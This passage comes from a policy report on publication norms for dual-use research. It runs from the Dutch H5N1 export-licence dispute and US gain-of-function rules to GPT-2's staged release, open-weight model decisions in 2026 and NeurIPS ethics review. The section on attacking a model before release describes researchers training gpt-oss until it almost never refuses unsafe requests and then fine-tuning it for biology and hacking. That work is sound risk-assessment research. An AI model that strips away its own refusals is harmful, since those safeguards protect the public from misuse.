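The Dutch government, unlike the American one, had a legal way to stop publication. European Union rules require an export licence to send certain information about dangerous pathogens outside the Union. The Dutch government said Fouchier needed a licence before he could send his paper to *Science*.

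Fouchier replied that his work was fundamental research, which the European rules also exempt. At other times he had described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which sounds more like applied research. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that he sometimes doubts whether purely fundamental research still exists in the life sciences, since scientists now think about applications from the start.

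At first Fouchier planned to publish without an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He then applied for the licence, and the government granted it in late April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in July 2015 because the centre already had its licence and so had no grounds for complaint. Three years of litigation had not clarified whether the government could demand a licence or where the line lay between fundamental and applied research. Van der Bruggen said that scientists generally assumed they would still have to ask for a licence.

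Export law was designed for goods that cross a border, and it fits scientific papers badly. In principle, a Dutch scientist could publish in a Dutch journal without a licence, even though people abroad could read the paper within minutes. It is also unclear how anyone would license a conference talk or a conversation in a bar. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult about security and politics at any stage of a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying its export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

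### From a list in 2012 to a ban in 2026

The US government concluded that it had intervened too late. Most of the rules it has written since apply when it decides whether to fund an experiment, before anyone writes a paper.

The first policy came out in the same week as the board's second vote and required federal agencies to look for "dual-use research of concern" among the projects they funded. The government's definition was narrower than the one the board had proposed in 2007, and the policy applied only to seven types of experiment on 15 named pathogens and toxins. If an agency could not reduce the risk in other ways, it could ask the researchers to withhold details voluntarily, or it could classify the work or stop funding it.

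NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins and found ten that met the definition, seven of them on flu. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other institutions a formal role in the reviews.

The debate then turned from terrorism to accidents. In 2014 workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and old vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or easier to spread, often called gain-of-function research. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department followed White House guidance from that January and adopted a special review for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen.

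In May 2024 the government combined the two systems in a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

The replacement, which ASPR published in July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. The NIH director called this the first explicit prohibition (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The ban covers seven outcomes, including making a pathogen easier to spread or changing which species it infects, if the result could seriously harm society. The government would probably have to refuse to fund both H5N1 studies now, though it funded them at the time.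 An independent board must review experiments that might produce one of these outcomes, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy has much less force over publication, where the government still only advises editors, as it did in 2011. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and it tells authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. It also recognises information hazards as one kind of serious harm.

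As of late 2026, the system is only partly in place. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the new review board exist. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

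Scientists on both sides of the older debate dislike the policy's wording. In the article on 虎嗅网, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, says the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

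### What a list can catch

The 2012 policy was easy to apply, an advantage its successor gave up. Researchers know whether they have anthrax in their freezer, and an administrator who isn't an expert can check a grant proposal against a list of 15 names. The policy would have flagged both H5N1 projects before they began, since it covered the virus and experiments to make it spread more easily.

The 2012 policy also left a good deal uncovered. In 2001, researchers had accidentally found a change to the mousepox virus that defeated vaccination, raising fears that somebody could do the same with smallpox. Gottron and Shea doubted that the policy would have applied to this work, because mousepox was not on the list. It also would not have covered advances in other fields, such as better ways of dispersing particles in air, or anything done without government money. At the time, the government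 paid for only about 53% of basic research and 42% of applied research in the United States.

The 2026 policy closes some of these gaps by covering any biological agent, but researchers now have to predict whether a result could seriously harm society. That criterion might cover much ordinary research as well as a mousepox experiment.

An AI list would be harder to write because AI has no close equivalent of a pathogen. The same code, processors and training methods go into harmless and harmful systems. No list would have included the drug-discovery program of 2021, since it became dangerous only when its makers reversed one of its goals. A general-purpose model can also have abilities that its developers did not plan and discover only after training, too late for a review at the funding stage. Funding conditions would not apply to much of the work anyway, because companies pay for it themselves.

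A list could still cover some specialised work, such as models trained on data about dangerous viruses or programs that predict how toxic a chemical is. Reviewers could check for these almost as easily as for anthrax. But the list would not cover general-purpose models, and a rule broad enough to include them would have to rely on predictions of harm, as the 2026 biology policy does.

That policy does not restrict most AI work. It allows purely computational research, even using a model to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a concern. Its ban and reviews apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. An American scientist therefore cannot use federal money to make a bird flu virus that spreads more easily between mammals, but can use it to build and publish a model that might design one. Bettelheim and Owens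 report a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release AI models for biology without basic safety assessments, which other life scientists could not skip.

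## GPT-2, 2019: an AI laboratory delays a release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, had to decide what to do with GPT-2, a general-purpose model it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue almost any passage a user typed in, and could write a plausible news story about something that had never happened. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable. Others contained errors, such as fires burning under water.

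OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the laboratory: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam. OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss publication norms.

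### Four releases in nine months

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the decision again after six months. In May it switched to a staged release and shared the two largest versions privately with research partners. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the whole process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Most of them worked at OpenAI, so the paper is largely the laboratory's account of its own decision.

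| 2019 | Size of the model released | Published with it | Average credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Template agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector | 6.91 |

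The versions with more parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) generally wrote better.

### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch produced the credibility scores. In an early experiment, a person picked the best of GPT-2's news stories, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, OpenAI reported in August.

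Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor, because anyone producing disinformation in bulk would want to do the same. They had the models continue the first sentence of a real article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The largest model scored only slightly higher than the second largest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away, although one complained that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story.

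OpenAI said in November that it was more inclined to release the full model because its output was only slightly more convincing than that of the second-largest model. This was a marginal-risk argument, and its baseline was a model that OpenAI itself had released three months earlier. The full model was clearly more convincing than the one released in May.

Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74% on text from the largest. Its stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%.

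The difference matters because most text online was written by people. Suppose a website has 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by machines, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine posts. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in 11 flags would be false.

Researchers at a Middlebury Institute centre that studies terrorism tested a more specific threat. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it learned to produce consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector missed most of the output, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The researchers therefore thought that even one or two flagged posts in 100 from the same network would be grounds for suspicion.

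OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. It saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

### Replication and rival choices

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a model of the full size. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University released one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. Neither student had worked on language models before. Their version performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran.

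The students argued that many others could also replicate GPT-2 and that defenders needed such models to detect fake text. They had tried several times to get technical details from OpenAI, without success. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

The Brown students saved a lot of work by adapting the code for Grover, a model that writes fake news. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built Grover to study how to detect such text. In May the team withheld Grover's larger versions and gave some researchers early access, much as OpenAI was doing with GPT-2. But Grover's code was available, and much of it, including the training settings, worked for GPT-2 with few changes. Because the two teams had decided separately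 which parts to release, the Grover team made it easier to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

Salesforce, a software company, released CTRL, a large language model that lets users specify the style of text they want, together with an analysis of its possible social effects. Solaiman and colleagues say that Salesforce had tried out a review process based on work by the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group. OpenAI was also working with the group on publication norms, but had delayed the release of GPT-2.

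The data and the model soon became commonplace. The students' copy of the training data still had nearly 500,000 downloads a month in 2023 (Brown University, *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, 2023). In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how to train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024).

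### Was it a publicity stunt?

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, and many of them wrote about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web accepted that such briefings were normal but thought an accurate headline would have said that OpenAI had improved a text generator. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in the same article that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

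Outsiders cannot determine OpenAI's motives, but the effect of the publicity is clearer. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage had prompted the forum discussions of misuse, which had died down by mid-May. Bostrom called this kind of risk an attention hazard. The publicity seems to have done little harm in this case, but a laboratory whose model would be more useful as a weapon should not announce it this way.

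### Did the delay hold up defensive research?

Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The Grover team had found that its model was the best detector of the model's own output, which suggested that defenders needed the generator itself. But OpenAI's detector, which was based on RoBERTa, a model that does not write text, did better than a detector of similar size based on GPT-2.

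Training a detector required plenty of text from the large model, since detectors trained on the smaller models' writing did worse on the larger ones'. OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each model under each of two settings, so defenders could still do a good deal without the weights. But only researchers OpenAI accepted as partners, such as those at Middlebury, could study how the full model behaved after fine-tuning.

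OpenAI had only four such partners, and each agreement took extensive negotiation. A developer that chooses its own critics may also discourage them from reporting anything unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. That would have addressed the complaint better than having OpenAI choose more partners.

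### Too long, too short, and the wrong analogy

The delay was too long if it was meant to keep the full model from people who could already rebuild it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was continuing mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

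The delay was too short if its purpose was to let defenders prepare. When OpenAI released the full model, its detector was still well below the accuracy the company had called necessary. A more convincing plan would have tied each release to a particular defence, or to the date when others were likely to release something similar. Later developers had no standard to follow. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no agreed period for a staged release, and that serious research on social effects can take anything from weeks to years.

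The phrase "responsible disclosure" came from computer security, but GPT-2 had no equivalent of the software maker who can write a patch. OpenAI had some idea of who the defenders were, since it talked to companies that disinformation campaigns might target and encouraged the public to be more sceptical. But these remedies are slow and partial, and "responsible disclosure" suggested that a fix was on the way. "Staged release", the term OpenAI adopted in May, was a more accurate description.

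### What the experiment could show

The trial was a poor test of whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI's monitoring could find careless people on public forums but not a government or a competent criminal gang, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. There was also no agreed way to measure misuse. OpenAI said that misuse of the August model might change its plans, but did not specify how much misuse, or what kind, would do so.

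The lack of visible misuse therefore has several possible explanations. The delay may have discouraged misuse, or skilled users may have hidden it. The model may also have been too unreliable to be worth the trouble. Solaiman and colleagues offer some evidence for this, as they found it difficult to get consistently convincing messages without a person checking them. If unreliability was the main reason, an immediate release might have done no more harm than the delayed one.

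The trial was more informative about coordination. Other laboratories voluntarily imitated the staged release, and Leahy's decision shows that persuasion can work. But OpenAI could not find out how far most replication efforts had got, since researchers usually keep quiet about unpublished work. It had also announced GPT-2 without knowing whether others were about to publish something similar. Like the physicists of 1939, it therefore could not judge how much time it would gain by delaying release.

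### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, but this time it kept the weights private and offered the model to approved users as an online service. Toby Shevlane, who had analysed the GPT-2 dispute with Allan Dafoe, cited this arrangement as an early example of what he called structured access. In *Structured access* (2022), he argued that the debate on publication norms had focused too much on which information to release.

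He reasoned that withholding some facts can work for medical records, because a doctor can share one fact about a patient and keep another private. It works badly for instructions and software, because no amount of information limits people to good uses. They know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it however they like. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output Microsoft's researchers considered often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users could not generate text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model.

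A hosted model avoids this problem because people can use it without having a copy, and the developer can withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous. The developer must also stop users from altering the model or building their own version, since they could then remove its safeguards. Shevlane thought outside researchers could still examine a private model by running approved tests on it remotely, which would answer part of Cohen's objection.

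The arrangement depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before a planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

Structured access also leaves the developer in charge of access. Shevlane replied that governments could regulate these decisions or developers could delegate them, but OpenAI made its own decisions about GPT-3. He acknowledged that OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the weights. Outsiders could therefore no longer tell how much it was giving up by being cautious.

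### Attacking a model before releasing it

OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it published two versions of gpt-oss. By then the commercial reasons had partly changed. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying customers wanted models they could customise and run on their own machines. OpenAI had postponed the release in July over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

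Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether the finished model refused dangerous requests. Such tests are a poor measure of the risk, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore took the role of an attacker, which they imagined as a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

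OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It lost none of its general ability. They then trained one copy on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

The biology training helped substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the model beat o3, OpenAI's leading closed model a few months earlier, on only one of the company's own biology tests, and by one point. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking exercises barely helped. The model failed to break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints from the researchers, mostly because it used its time poorly and stopped too soon.

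OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach the company's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that an attacker could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

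This was much better than the process in 2019. OpenAI had a threshold before it started, and it tested what a determined attacker could do rather than waiting for one to appear. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that better tools might bring out more of the model's capabilities. Attackers can also keep trying newer methods on the same weights for years after OpenAI's decision, which had to be based on one summer's evidence.

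OpenAI also set the threshold and judged the result, although SecureBio ran some of the tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this kind of assessment for relying on internal rules and a standard that keeps changing. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests.

Each release raises the baseline for judging the next, and Wallace and colleagues themselves urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

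### Decisions in 2026

Thinking Machines faced this problem when it released Inkling in July 2026. Mira Murati, who leads the company, was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access and trained a version of the model to bring out its most harmful abilities. It released the weights after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

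Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) accepts that this comparison is not enough, and says that a developer should also ask whether defenders are ready. For more capable models, the company proposes widening access to a single model in stages. The developer might first offer a monitored service or give vetted defenders access, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. This would give defenders the most capable version early, whereas OpenAI's public releases in 2019 started with the weakest.

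Other developers can still change the baseline. In the same month, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies, but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

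Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In September Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the underlying point is sound because Z.ai cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

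China's government has not settled the matter either. Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

The time a developer can gain by keeping its weights private has changed little since 2019. That year, the two students at Brown released their copy of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced the original. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

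## Conference rules since 2020: impact statements and ethics review

While OpenAI could decide only how to release its own models, a conference can set rules for anyone who wants an accepted paper to help them win jobs and grants. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's "broader impact", covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, "both positive and negative".

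The organisers could also reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, an online discussion from the time, quotes their examples: work that creates or reinforces unfair bias, and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Most dual-use research fits neither description, because its purpose is legitimate.

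### Four years of ethics reviews

In 2020, NeurIPS technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. A pool of 22 ethics reviewers then assessed the 13 flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, according to the organisers' summary in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Some authors had to discuss risks more clearly, and others had to remove a problematic dataset. The post's author thought there could be good reasons for the four rejections, but could not tell what criteria the organisers had used.

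In 2021 NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers, even those unlikely to be accepted. Bengio, Raji and colleagues explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021) that the aim was to prompt reflection, not to police submissions. NAACL, a conference on language technology, introduced a similar process that year, described in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* by Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021).

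| Conference | Submissions | Papers flagged | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Over 9,000 | 13 reviewed | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | Not reported | About 150 | 7, of which 6 later accepted | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | Not reported | Not reported |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not reported | Not reported |

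Successive organisers gave different counts of flagged papers for 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 500, while NeurIPS (2023) later gave 474. Luccioni and her colleagues recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers on datasets but left the decision to others.

Most of these reviews had little to do with misuse. In 2023, reviewers flagged 122 main-track papers for discrimination or bias and 76 for inappropriate applications. Other concerns included privacy, copyright and plagiarism. But dual-use problems did come up. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues found that some researchers had written about generating realistic fake content without reflecting enough on misinformation, and that some had described attacks on publicly deployed systems without first adequately warning the people responsible for those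 systems.

### Which papers reviewers flagged

Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. For 97% of the papers flagged in 2021, only one reviewer had raised a concern. NeurIPS also had two independent committees review 882 of that year's papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three papers in common. The committees agreed more about quality, but about half of the accepted papers would still change if the process were run again, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

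When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed about whether it raised an ethical issue in about 26% of cases and agreed that it raised none in about 35%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers for ethics review simply because they disliked them.

The papers that nobody flagged are more worrying. Late in the 2021 process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found overlooked papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. They had to do the same in 2022. Voice cloning is a standard example of dual-use AI, so reviewers who miss it will probably also miss less familiar risks. The organisers recommended automatic searches and better guidance for reviewers.

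### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was just "Not applicable", and the longest, in the GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words. About 10% of authors in effect declined to write a statement, as the rules allowed. The share was 25% for theoretical work and 2% for applied work.

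The researchers also counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. They called this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit or a danger without using any of those words. Still, the counts are consistent with the work of Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 of the statements more closely and found that some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any. The most common themes in that sample were bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%).

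Authors had little reason to do more, since NeurIPS set no standard of quality for the statements and gave little guidance. Some authors may have confused them with the impact sections of grant applications, which are meant to advertise benefits. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed authors for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020). As Ashurst and colleagues report, the vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half less than one. Only 16% had sought outside help.

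In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. One question was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, but they could answer no.

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 32.9% of them. The researchers then read a random sample of 231. Only 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five (2%) had put one into practice. (The study also says that NeurIPS could not reject papers on ethical grounds alone in 2020, which the organisers' own figures contradict.)

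Thirty-three of the statements mentioned malicious users, usually as something outside the authors' control. Other authors said that their paper shared the risks of its subfield and added no new ones. This is the marginal-risk argument again, with the same weakness that no author has to address the total risk.

### Did any of this change research?

None of these studies shows that writing a statement changed what anyone chose to study or release. Ashurst and colleagues thought one year was too short to judge. The share of papers with a statement fell from about 90% in 2020 to a third in 2021, which suggests that most authors had not formed a habit of writing them, although the two studies identified statements differently.

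There is better evidence that ethics reviews changed papers. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. Reviewers asked authors to add something in two-thirds of the reviews, usually more discussion or documentation, and to remove something in 6%, in one case an example of an attack. Authors who replied were always willing to make at least some of the changes. But they were hoping for acceptance, and NeurIPS checked whether they had followed the advice only for papers it had accepted conditionally. The sample also leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews were private.

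The requirement may have had more influence on institutions. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started reviewing their own projects partly because of the NeurIPS process. But the organisers are describing their own influence here, and they do not report whether the internal reviews stopped or changed anything. The 2025 study of papers on cyberattack agents also found that a gap remains between mentioning a danger and acting on it.

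NeurIPS could investigate this, since it already runs randomised experiments on its review process. For instance, it could give detailed guidance and examples to a random group of authors, then compare how they and other authors release their code and models.

### The rules in 2026

The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) still requires a checklist but no impact section. Authors should consider negative effects and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. Discussing them in the main text leaves less room for results, because the main text is limited to nine pages. The organisers tell reviewers that a "no" to some checklist questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for candour about possible harms.

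NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, and lists the 2022 article on the drug-discovery model as further reading. It does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under the code, authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and models with a high risk of misuse should be released with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. That requirement is a weak safeguard, because someone planning fraud will accept it anyway. Authors should also share the information that outsiders need to examine their work, including code and model weights, but are left to work out how to reconcile this with the duty to safeguard high-risk models.

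Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but not reject it. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. When they have done so, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit, according to a call for ethics reviewers from NeurIPS (2026).

Other venues have adopted parts of this system. ICLR introduced a code of ethics for its 2021 conference. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language technology conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. It also asks authors to discuss positive or negative effects on society.

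### The Montreal proposals

In 2020 and 2021, two groups proposed broader changes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) followed two workshops held with the Partnership on AI, and made six recommendations:

1. Create tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, and keep a record of papers rejected as too risky.
2. Allow extra pages for negative results.
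3. Build a network of peers who consider how a model would affect people in different social positions.
4. Require impact statements at all conferences and journals.
5. Have researchers publish the results and social effects they expect before they begin.
6. Change peer review so that riskier papers face stricter requirements.

Conferences have adopted only some of what the report proposed, and not necessarily because of the report. NeurIPS has ethics reviewers from many disciplines, and in 2026 it accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result. But it dropped compulsory impact statements a year after introducing them. It judges finished papers, so authors do not have to publish their expectations in advance. It makes reviews of rejected papers public only if the authors choose.

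The institute also listed seven possible drawbacks. Stricter norms might hold back innovation, slow publication and make publishers feel they had lost control. Reviewers might exclude people who are already marginalised, and companies might suppress inconvenient findings by calling them dangerous. The public might trust a risky paper more because it had passed review, and rejected work might move to a "black market" where nobody scrutinises it.

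The worry about exclusion has some basis. Of the NeurIPS papers in 2020, 67% had an author at a North American institution, and only three had one at an African institution. The institute suggested that publishers publicly list rejected papers and the reasons for rejection, so that anyone could check for bias. But listing a paper that was rejected because it might help a poisoner would create an attention hazard. An appeal to a confidential second panel, which the institute also outlined, would be safer.

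The institute thought a black market was unlikely because researchers need recognised venues to advance their careers. But it underestimated preprints, which give researchers readers and a dated record of their discovery whatever a conference decides.

### A scoring rule and its flaws

In its sixth recommendation, the institute outlined a way to score risk. Each possible harm has a weight that reflects how bad it would be. Each reviewer rates how likely each harm is from 0 to 5, multiplies each rating by the harm's weight and adds up the products. The organisers average the reviewers' totals. If the average exceeds a threshold, they can reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions.

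Suppose the threshold is 50 and three reviewers rate a paper on designing molecules. The first has worked on chemical weapons and the other two have not. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| Risk | Weight | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone make a weapon | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks private data | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives biased results | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
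| **Weighted total** | | **103** | **10** | **7** |

The average is (103 + 10 + 7) ÷ 3 = 40, so the paper passes, even though the only reviewer who understood the danger gave it the highest possible rating.

The rule can fail even when reviewers agree. If all three give the weapon risk a 2 and everything else a 0, the average is 20 × 2 = 40, and the paper passes again. A paper on a program that sorts job applications might have eight minor risks, each with a weight of 4. If every reviewer gives each risk a 2, the average is 8 × 4 × 2 = 64, and the organisers stop that paper. Reviewers could also raise a total by splitting one risk into several.

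Giving catastrophes a much larger weight would help with the second problem. For the first, it would be better to let one reviewer's serious concern trigger a closer look, whatever the others think. At NeurIPS, a single flag is already enough for an ethics review. An averaging rule might well have dismissed most of the papers flagged in 2021, when two reviewers almost never flagged the same paper. Acting on a single concern produces more false alarms, but catching a dangerous paper is worth reading some harmless ones twice.

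The institute acknowledged that its procedure might wrongly classify some papers as low-risk, but argued that applying strict standards to every paper was unrealistic given how many there are.

### The Partnership on AI's proposals

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations too, two for each of three groups.

| For whom | Recommendation | Adopted? |
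|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report a paper's contribution, purpose, possible consequences and use of computing power | Partly, through checklists |
| Researchers | Discuss consequences routinely with colleagues | Unknown |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early in a project | By some institutions, including Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harms | Unknown, though NeurIPS asks its reviewers to reward candour |
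| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors have considered consequences | Partly, since NeurIPS reviewers consider its code of ethics |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate review of the risks | Yes, at NeurIPS (from 2020) and NAACL |

Under the last two recommendations, technical reviewers would judge whether the authors had thought carefully about harm, and a mixed group of experts would judge how dangerous the work was. If the experts relied only on the authors' own list of dangers, honest authors would be more likely to face rejection, and others would learn to leave dangers out. For a risky paper that was otherwise good enough to accept, the experts would look for a safer way to publish it, such as cutting some details, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

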